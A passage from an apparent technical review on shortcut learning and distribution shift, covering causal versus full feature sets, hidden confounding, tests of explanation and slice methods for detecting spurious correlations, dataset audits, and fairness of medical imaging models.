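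Models that used all the features weren't more fragile either. In seven tasks, they lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than models that used only causal features. The causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they simply gave the most common answer. They did essentially that in seven tasks, so they had learned little that could fail in a new domain.

One objection is that the strict causal sets left out real causes, while the guarantee holds only if all of them are included. In two intensive-care tasks, for example, the causal set had 5 of the 7,491 features. The arguably causal sets partly address this objection, but their results also weaken the case for using every feature. In 15 tasks, models with those sets lost about as much accuracy in the new domain as models with all the features. Much of the causal sets' disadvantage may therefore come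 from leaving out probable causes.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few mistakes in sorting features into causal and non-causal could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. The only subsets that clearly beat the full set were in a task about whether students would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all lacked the skill that the question tested, which is plainly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't support using only causal features.

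In the eight tasks with enough data to test them, specialised methods that look for relationships shared by all the training domains never outperformed standard models trained on arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data usually found none. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, though it is more likely a result.

Earlier work on images showed signs of this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods on seven multi-domain datasets. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that a handful of training domains isn't enough to confirm that the conditions these methods need are met, and that the methods may discard information the model needs in the new domain.

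### What the effects of a disease add

The diabetes task shows why a feature can help without being a cause. The models had to predict whether a person in an American health survey had a diagnosis of diabetes. Nastl and Hardt sorted the 25 features like this:

| Role | Number | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status | Research links them to the risk of diabetes |
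| Arguably causal only | 13 | Body mass index, diet, exercise | They affect the risk, but a diagnosis may also change them |
| Effects | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, health insurance | Diabetes damages health, and its cost encourages people to get insurance |
| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey | No clear causal role |

Suppose 12% of people have diabetes, and 70% of people with diabetes have high blood pressure, compared with 30% of everyone else. The chance of diabetes is then 24% for someone with high blood pressure and 6% for someone without it. Lowering a person's blood pressure would not cure their diabetes, but the reading is still good evidence of whether they have it.

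Now suppose that in a new domain, 40% of people without diabetes have high blood pressure. The true chances of diabetes become 19% for people with high blood pressure and 6% for people without it, so the old model's 24% and 6% are still better estimates than 12% for everyone. If the figure is 50% instead, the true chances are 16% and 8%, and using blood pressure makes the old model less accurate overall than predicting 12% for everyone.

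Five of the 16 tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt classed as effects. Models using only these features were no more accurate than always predicting the most common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. The diabetes example suggests how a feature can fail alone but help when combined with others. High blood pressure alone never raises the chance of diabetes above 50%, so a model with no other feature would always predict "no diabetes". But it could change the prediction for someone whose weight and habits already put their chance near 50%. In the real diabetes task, the choice of features changed accuracy in the new domain by only about one percentage point.

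### The cost of extra features

The model must estimate a weight for every extra feature, and errors in those estimates make its predictions less accurate. In ordinary linear regression with *n* examples, *p* features and noise variance σ², these errors add σ²*p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) to the expected squared error. With 1,000 examples, that is 67% of the noise variance for 400 features and 4% for 40.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) measured how much using every feature increases error in 3,450 simulated tasks with up to 1,000 features and no distribution shift. They compared the full set with the Markov boundary, the smallest set that makes all the other features redundant. It consists of the outcome's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Restricting a model to the true boundary cut the median error by 35% for ridge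 regression, a simple linear method, but by only 4% for XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees and already ignores many useless features.

In practice, the Markov boundary has to be estimated from data. When Wan and colleagues did this, models restricted to the estimated boundary rarely outperformed models that used every feature, although ridge regression often benefited. Omitting a needed feature did more harm than keeping a useless one. These results support dropping redundant features, but not features that are effects of the target, since the Markov boundary includes them.

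### Causes that nobody recorded

The guarantee can also fail when a table leaves out a cause. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026) attributes results like Nastl and Hardt's to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the features and the outcome and differs between domains. For example, a state's economic policy might affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

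Suppose three clinics prescribe a drug for high blood pressure, and each extra milligram lowers a patient's pressure by 1 point. Clinics with sicker patients prescribe higher doses, but nobody records how sick the patients are. The records do include the number of visits per year, which doesn't affect blood pressure but is higher for sicker patients.

| Clinic | Average dose | Visits per year | Average blood pressure |
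|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 mg | 1 | 140 |
| B | 20 mg | 2 | 150 |
| C (new) | 30 mg | 3 | 160 |

One model uses only the dose, with its true effect, and takes the average level at A and B as its baseline. It predicts 130 for clinic C, which is 30 points too low. A model that also uses visits can learn from A and B that each extra visit goes with 20 more points at the same dose, and it correctly predicts 160. Visits help because they are a proxy for the missing cause, though they are not a cause themselves.

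A model trained on the pooled doses and pressures from clinics A and B might learn that higher doses raise blood pressure, which is false in each clinic. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues reproduced it in simulated data, where ordinary regression and three methods designed for new domains all learned the wrong direction. Adding a proxy for the hidden factor improved the predictions.

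According to *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020), causal features are still minimax under hidden confounding if the changes to the features remove the confounding, as random assignment of doses would. In linear settings, they are also minimax if the changes create unlimited variation in every direction.

Reddy and colleagues go further and argue that a model should learn relationships specific to each environment, meaning each domain. They derive this equation for cases where a hidden factor affects both features and outcome, and where the features either all cause the outcome or all result from it:

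$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\phi(X);Y\mid E)-I(\phi(X);Y\mid\hat Y)$$

*I* is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another, *Ŷ* is the prediction, φ(*X*) is the model's internal representation of the features, and *E* is the environment. The right side of the equation is the information that the features give about the outcome within each environment, minus the part that the prediction doesn't use. Nothing in the equation favors features that behave the same way in every environment.

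But the equation holds only if the features are as informative in the pooled data as they are within each environment, and hidden confounding can prevent that. In the clinic example, a dose of 15 mg goes with a pressure of 135 at clinic A and 155 at clinic B, so the dose is less informative when the clinic is unknown. The equation therefore doesn't hold in every case of hidden confounding, but the simpler claim that a proxy can help doesn't depend on it.

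Reddy and colleagues also tested Nastl and Hardt's three feature sets on real data. The table gives average accuracy in new domains. Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation are methods that favour relationships shared by all the training domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
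| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The causal set did worst with every method, but the full set beat the arguably causal set with only two of the five methods. With XGBoost, moving from the causal to the arguably causal set gained 6.8 percentage points, and including all the remaining features gained another 0.3. The evidence against a very strict causal set is therefore much stronger than the evidence for including every feature. These are averages over randomly chosen settings, so careful tuning could change how the methods compare. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that boosting methods handle these shifts better than existing methods designed for new domains.

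It is less certain that hidden confounding is the reason. Reddy and colleagues infer it from differences between domains, which could have other causes. For instance, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the mechanism itself may differ between states. Nastl and Hardt similarly note that smaller classes may improve teaching in Tennessee but do much less in California. Some of the measurements are also implausible. In seven of eight datasets, Reddy and colleagues estimate that the domain adds about 2 units of information about the outcome once the features are known, but a yes-or-no outcome can contain at most 1 bit.

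### How large the shift must be

Nastl and Hardt also simulated data in which they knew every cause and controlled the size of the shift. They varied the outcome, the features and the hidden factors separately. Using all the features gave the best accuracy in the new domain, except when a strong shift changed only the effects of the outcome, where causal features did better. The published curves are examples with randomly drawn mechanisms, so they don't establish how strong a shift must be in general for causal features to do better.

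Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate the turning point exactly for a simple model of skin cancer. The outcome is the sum of two causes plus noise, and each of two symptoms is the outcome plus noise of its own. Each noise term has a standard deviation of 1. In a new population, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount *t*, while the other symptom depends on the outcome just as before. The average squared errors are:

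| Features used | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The error with all four features is 1/3 + *t*²/9. Using all four is the best choice until *t* reaches about 1.22, and it still gives a lower error than using the causes alone until about 2.45. Even after a very large shift, the best set includes a symptom. That symptom is useful because its relationship to the disease is invariant, meaning it stays the same in both populations.

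A developer seldom knows the size of the shift or which symptom is stable, but may have a few labelled cases from the new population. Kostin and colleagues work out when these are enough for linear models. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train one model for each candidate set of features on the old data, and another model on part of the new data alone.
2. Discard the candidates that differ too much from the model trained on new data.
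3. Combine the remaining candidates using the rest of the new cases, discard those too far from the combination, and repeat.

Under certain conditions, including bounded data and a minimum number of new cases, the following holds with probability at least 1 − α:

$$\text{excess error}\ \le\ \min\left\{C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{n},\ \ \varepsilon^{*}+\Delta_{\max}+3r\right\}$$

The excess error is the squared error beyond that of the best linear model for the new population. The first term in the brackets is the usual bound for a model trained only on the new data, where *d* is the number of features, *n* the number of new cases and *C* a constant, so the old data can't make the guarantee worse than that. In the other term, ε\* is the excess error of the best candidate, Δ<sub>max</sub> is the extra error from candidates that are slightly worse but too close to the best to rule out, and *r*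 reflects the limited amount of old data.

If two candidates differ in error by Δ, roughly 1/Δ new cases are enough to benefit from the better one. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably do so with far fewer cases. In linear systems where the shift adds to the features, the error gap between stable and unstable candidates grows with *t*², so doubling a large shift cuts the number of cases needed to about a quarter, until it reaches the required minimum. In the skin cancer simulation, four new cases were too few to rule out bad candidates after a medium shift, but eight gave much smaller errors.

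The researchers also tried the procedure on a light tunnel, a physical device whose parts experimenters can alter separately, and on the activity of ten genes in single cells. They report that the results support the theory. In the gene experiment, an established causal method accepted no candidate set, so they tried all 512 subsets of the other nine genes as predictors of the tenth. That experiment therefore tests their way of choosing between models but not whether knowing the causes helps.

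Some methods fall between using only causes and using every predictive feature. *Causality-oriented robustness* proposes a method that gives up some accuracy on familiar data to protect against shifts. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal structure to guide how it builds new features from existing ones. On American census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when the researchers moved them from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method that built features from correlations did worse than the original features in two of the three shifts. These results support some use of causal knowledge, but they don't show that a developer should delete any of the original features.

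Which features to use therefore depends on how large the shift will be and whether the table includes all the causes. If the shift is small, extra features usually help even when all the causes are included. If the shift is large and all the causes are included, using only the causes limits the loss of accuracy, though adding a stable effect is better still. If important causes are missing, the guarantee no longer applies, and a non-causal feature may be the best substitute. Removing features can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

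Nastl and Hardt's domains were mostly existing regions and groups of people, where a link such as the one between diabetes and blood pressure may weaken without disappearing. Attackers who alter inputs can cause much larger shifts. The link between hospital A's marker and pneumonia is also unusually fragile, because it could vanish as soon as the hospital puts the same marker on films from another district.

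## Can debugging find a shortcut nobody suspected?

Debugging sometimes finds shortcuts that nobody suspected. A radiologist noticed the chest drains by reading a model's errors, and Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the source tag on the horse photographs by reading heatmaps. But these successes don't show how often such methods fail, because nobody knows how many shortcuts remain in models that passed inspection.

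The failure rate matters to all three views about which check to trust, because researchers must suspect a shortcut before they can test for it, even with a counterfactual edit. Unless a tool proposes text patterns automatically, that suspicion has to come from a model's errors or from explanations of its predictions.

### Planting a known artefact

Researchers can measure the failure rate by creating the shortcut themselves, in three steps:

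1. Add an artefact, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and train a model on them. Train another model that has no reason to use the artefact.
2. Confirm that the first model relies on the artefact and that the other does not.
3. Show a person the models' explanations without mentioning the artefact, or give them to an automatic method, and see whether the artefact comes to light.

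The planted artefact is usually almost perfectly correlated with its class, so it should be easier to find than most natural shortcuts. A method that misses it will therefore probably do no better on real hospital data, and even one that finds it may miss subtler shortcuts.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, used this design to test 15 attribution methods. They placed every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model sorted pictures of empty skies and empty forests into "bird" and "dog" 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They also created three other faults, which have nothing to do with shortcuts:

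| Fault | How the researchers created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Birds always against sky, dogs always in bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Little difference between images with right and wrong labels |
| Damaged model | Replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer | Several methods gave almost the same heatmap as before |
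| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other images | Heatmaps often looked like those of a model trained on clothing |

The result for damaged models is a reason to be cautious about the tools. A heatmap that barely changes when the network's upper layers are randomized provides little information about what those layers learned. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to discover the horse tag, had this problem.

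Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition models. The testers saw photographs of dogs, a model's predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for the three heatmap methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model; 2, 2 and 3 for the model with a spurious background; and 1, 2 and 1 for the model with wrong labels.

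Most testers who saw the background model said that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Looking for wrong predictions is a poor way to find shortcuts, since a model that relies on one usually gives the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might behave differently in a task they know less about than dogs, where they couldn't spot wrong answers so easily.

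### When the artefact is unknown

In the bird and dog images, the background filled most of the picture and anyone could see it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the test harder. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to detect arthritis) and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a slight blur of the background. To confirm reliance, they calculated a spurious score:

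$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x^{+})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here *x* is an image without the artefact, *x*⁺ is the same image with it, *f* gives the model's answer, and *j* is the class that had the artefact in training. The score is the share of images for which adding the artefact switches the model's answer to *j*. In the hospital example, the marker model labels every film from B healthy. Replacing B's marker with A's would switch all of those labels to "pneumonia", giving a score of 1, while the lung model would score 0. The researchers treated a model as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts.

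They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the artefact. A similarity of 1 means the two heatmaps are identical, and the researchers counted values above 0.75 as high. In each cell below, the first number is for a model that relied on the tag and the second is for a clean model, both given images with the tag.

| Attribution method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
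|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The methods could point to a visible tag when the model relied on it, but their scores were nearly as high when it did not. With dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps matched the tag better when the model did not rely on it (0.76) than when it did (0.71). A developer who saw a highlighted tag could have concluded little about that model without editing the image. The stripes gave similar results, and none of the methods reliably exposed the blur.

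The 2022 study also covered the case where a developer has only images without the artefact. For the tag and the bone-age task, three of the four methods produced heatmaps for the reliant and the clean model with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a developer. By their own scale, though, these values mean the heatmaps looked rather different. How much this difference matters depends on how much the heatmaps of two clean models would also differ. The case may also be less common than it sounds, because test images drawn from the same collection as the training images will usually contain the shortcut.

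Concept activation measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. It struggled with the blur even when they included it. When they left the artefact off the list, the scores for the remaining concepts did not distinguish a model that relied on the artefact from one that did not.

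The third kind ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. If the model relied on the artefact, more of the top-ranked examples for an image with the artefact also contained it. This worked even for blur. However, the developer has to choose the right image and know what to look for in the examples.

Finally, Adebayo and colleagues tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told only some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median recommendation on the same five-point scale.

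| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Reliant model, not told | Clean model, told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew what to look for and saw concept scores rejected the model that relied on the shortcut. Among people who didn't know what to look for, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the clean model a median rating of 4 and the reliant one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have made people less sure without showing them what was wrong.

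### Is the information there at all?

A person may miss a shortcut in a heatmap because the heatmap contains no trace of it or because the trace is too subtle. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to the 2022 study by separating these possibilities. They first criticised the study's measures by showing that, on simple images of shapes, pure noise in place of the heatmaps still scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, where a perfect explanation scored 1. The same similarity score can evidently mean different things for different images.

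Their alternative replaces the human with a classifier that sees one explanation and guesses whether it came from a reliant model or a clean one. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss *L* in bits is:

$$L\approx 1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_{\text{reliant}},\,E_{\text{clean}})$$

*E* is the distribution of explanations from each kind of model. *D*<sub>JS</sub>, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead, where 0.5 is chance.

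For each artefact, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and scored it on the other 30 of each. In each cell below, the first number is for dSprites (simple flat shapes) and the second is for 3dshapes (simple solid shapes).

| Artefact | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
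| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier almost perfectly identified models that relied on the artefact, using heatmaps of images that did not contain it and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues report that a person would see no obvious sign of this reliance in those heatmaps.

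This result corrects the claim that explanations carry no information about an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't help a developer who has one model and doesn't suspect a shortcut. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as reliant on that artefact or clean. Anyone who can build such a set already knows the artefact and could test for it more simply by adding it to an image. A classifier that learned from squares and stripes and then recognised models that rely on noise would answer the objection better. The classifier may also have picked up some other effect of training on altered images. Cardozo and colleagues couldn't clearly explain why extracted concepts differed between the two kinds of model on images without the artefact.

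### What people conclude from slices

Slice methods group similar errors, and a person then looks at each group and says what its members share. Earlier evaluations often assumed that a group was useful if people could describe it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether the descriptions were true. They used the natural mistakes of a network that recognises objects in everyday photographs, rather than planted ones.

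Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs. Some groups came from the slice methods Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the network's errors. For each group, the students described a kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on. The researchers looked for other photographs that fitted the description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the network's accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

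| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Average number of photographs (of 20) that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's groups were as easy to describe as Domino's, but about half of the descriptions were wrong. Across the two methods, the number of photographs that fitted a description barely correlated with whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions.

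Suppose a network detects 80% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind fences. Among 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it misses 40. A slice method that looks for similar errors might show a developer 20 of the 200, including 15 of the misses. The developer would see a fence in every picture and many mistakes, and would wrongly blame the fence. Johnson and colleagues suspect that searching for high error rates directly produces such unrepresentative samples.

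People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups from the two slice methods and all different for 30%. Broccoli on pizza was one of the clear cases. The study is small, and even a correct description identifies only a weakness, which may not come from a shortcut. But the results show that a developer should test a description on fresh examples before collecting data or changing the model because of it.

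### Letting a generator propose the change

Some methods do not require people to spot the shortcut. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to make a small, realistic change that flips the model's answer. A teacher, normally an expert in the subject, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label and retrains the model.

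In the hospital example, the generator could flip the marker model's answer for a healthy patient at B by adding A's marker to the film. A radiologist would still label the patient healthy. The altered film would then join the few films of healthy patients that have A's marker, which weakens the link between marker and disease. The radiologist needs to know what pneumonia looks like but doesn't need to suspect the marker. In principle, the method works even if the training data contain no healthy patients from A.

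In a reproducibility study from April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with Group DRO, last-layer retraining and two other repairs. Those two look for the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the shortcut, then either remove it or penalise the model for responding to it. When data was scarce and the spurious link was very strong, CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently, and methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't.

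All the repairs except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested these repairs once with the true labels and once with labels from spectral relevance analysis, the heatmap clustering method that revealed the aeroplane padding. The clustering worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. The problem with small groups is a serious weakness because a developer is also least likely to notice the shortcut in other ways when a group is very small.

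The good result for CFKD warrants some caution. Bender also helped to develop the method, so a comparison by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence. In large experiments, an unbiased model can replace the human teacher. This makes the experiments practical but doesn't show how reliably busy experts would judge thousands of altered images. The generator must also be able to produce the relevant change. If it can't alter a scanner's faint noise pattern, for example, the teacher will never see an image that differs only in that pattern.

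### Auditing the data before training

Another approach is to look for possible shortcuts in the data before any model exists. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built for this purpose. G-AUDIT scores every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the width of the image, on utility and detectability. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high.

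Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

$$I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *H*(*Y*|*A*) is what remains once the attribute is known. In the hospital example, half of all patients are ill, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.47 bits, because the odds are then nine to one for or against illness. The hospital's utility is the difference, 0.53 bits, before G-AUDIT adjusts for chance and the number of categories.

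To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a model to predict the attribute from the input and calculates the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. When the disease affects the image, a model could predict that an image comes from hospital A just because it shows pneumonia, which is common there. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models on sick and healthy patients, so that neither can use the disease to predict the hospital. It doesn't split the data by label when the input causes the label, because doing so could create a false link. For example, if either an injury or a disease can kill a patient, then among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had the disease.

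Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

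The researchers had resized all the photographs to the same dimensions, yet a network could still recover the original height and width, which are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example of how a model can come to associate a camera and a ruler with cancer. Photographs from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic may be taken with different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures more often include a ruler for measuring growth.

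Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage a shortcut with a utility of only about 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark that any model could detect, varied its link with the label, and trained a model each time. They tested each model on images in which the link was reversed. At a utility like that of image height, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real shortcut is harder to detect than the artificial mark and its link with the disease seldom reverses completely.

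On two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language in 5,201 passages from medical records, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature, for instance, appeared in the data as a negative number. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it may be a legitimate feature for predicting deaths because it indicates how ill a patient is. The researchers acknowledge that someone with medical knowledge has to decide which flagged attributes are legitimate.

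Few developers would have suspected image height, so this kind of audit can find surprises, but only among attributes that a person or machine has recorded. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version for medical images, reports that the screening reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts in tests with hundreds of trained models. But the screening needs a record of which images contain the artefact. If nobody had recorded the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, G-AUDIT could not have identified it, though it could have flagged the hospital. According to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), the researchers hope that regulators as well as developers will use the tool. A flagged attribute indicates a risk in the data, so a regulator would still have to test whether a particular model relies on it.

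### How far detection methods agree

If no single method is reliable, a developer could run many and check whether they agree. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 detection methods in one software package and compares 13 of them. All 13 work on embeddings, the lists of internal values a network produces for each input. They test whether the embeddings contain information about an attribute, such as the patient's sex, beyond what the label explains.

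The researchers first ran 12 methods on artificial embeddings in which they had planted a difference between two groups. The size of the difference is in standard deviations. They left out the thirteenth method because it needs two attributes at once.

| Planted difference | Methods that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| 0.8 or more | 8 of 12 |

Three of the methods also raised an alarm every time there was no difference, so they account for three of the five alarms in the first row. Four methods never raised one, however large the difference. Cajas and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that raises an alarm only when at least seven methods agree. It gave no false alarms but missed the difference of 0.2.

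On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, six to eight of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex, depending on which of seven networks produced the embeddings. For age and race, the count was six or seven. But three of the 13 methods always raise an alarm, and the researchers advise leaving them out of such counts. Of the remaining ten, three to five detected sex, and the count for age and race was three or four. Even these counts may be too high, because a fourth method also gave constant false alarms on artificial embeddings with 512 values, and real embeddings are often longer. Agreement was higher on CelebA's portraits, where seven of the ten methods detected each of three known links with gender, such as blond hair.

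Cajas and colleagues argue that disagreement between methods is informative because they detect different patterns. Simple linear tests found information about sex in most of the X-ray embeddings but never about race, while a clustering method flagged both. They suggest that the networks store information about race in a more scattered form. That may be right, but some of the detections of race may also be false positives. Nobody planted the information in the X-rays, so there is no known answer to check the results against.

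The methods also measure only whether a model encodes an attribute, and the researchers warn that a positive result doesn't prove that the model depends on the attribute or harms anyone. The package needs a label for each attribute it examines, so a developer has to specify a suspected attribute before any of the 13 methods can test for it.

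## Does removing a shortcut make a model fairer?

Removing a demographic shortcut can make a model fairer, but the gain depends on the training data and often doesn't carry over to another hospital. Researchers suspect such shortcuts because networks trained only to detect disease also learn to encode a patient's age, sex and race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model that encoded more of this information than radiologists could infer from the images and often missed disease in female, younger and Black patients. The encoding may have caused the missed diagnoses, but finding both in one model doesn't prove it.

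### Equal error rates

Here, a model is fair if its error rates are the same in every group of patients, meaning that it misses the disease in the same share of sick patients and raises false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. Researchers call this separation or equalised odds. Two other common definitions are independence, which requires the same share of positive results in each group, and sufficiency, which requires a given result to mean the same risk of disease in each group.

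The definitions can disagree about the same model. If the patients of hospitals A and B are the groups, the two pneumonia models compare as follows:

| | Marker model, A / B | Lung model, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients it detects | 100% / 0% | 85% / 85% |
| Healthy patients it calls sick | 100% / 0% | 15% / 15% |
| All patients it calls sick | 100% / 0% | 78% / 22% |
| Positive results that are correct | 90% / none given | 98% / 39% |

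The lung model has equal error rates, so it is fair by the first definition but not by the other two. When a disease is more common in one group, only a perfect model can have both equal error rates and results that mean the same in each group.

### When age is both a risk factor and a shortcut

Older people are more likely to have many diseases, and ageing also changes how a chest looks on an X-ray. A model that gives older patients a higher probability of disease may be using a real risk factor. But if it gives age too much weight, it will raise false alarms for healthy older people and miss disease in younger people. The same problem affects men with breast cancer and dark-skinned people with melanoma, because few patients with these diseases belong to those groups.

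In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) treat the effect of an attribute such as age as the sum of a useful part and a harmful part. They define a shortcut as the part that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. By this definition, even a true cause of the disease can become a shortcut, and the user has to decide how much improvement is considerable. They measure fairness by error rates because another criterion, independence, would require the same share of positive results in every age group, even when age affects the disease.

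### How shortcut testing works

The main experiment used X-rays from the NIH and a model that detects effusion, or fluid around the lungs. It had five steps:

1. Train a network to detect effusion, and add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal values.
2. Vary how the age output influences training. Positive settings push the network to encode age, and negative settings push it to discard age. With 25 settings and five random starts for each, this produces 125 models.
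3. Freeze each network, train a simple linear predictor of age on its internal values, and record the average error in years.
4. Measure how much each model's error rates change with age.
5. Leave out models that detect effusion poorly (an AUC below 0.8), and calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness of the rest.

The third step is informative only if the results vary widely. A network trained directly to predict age was off by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the mean age for everyone was off by 13.6 years. The models' errors covered most of the range between these two values.

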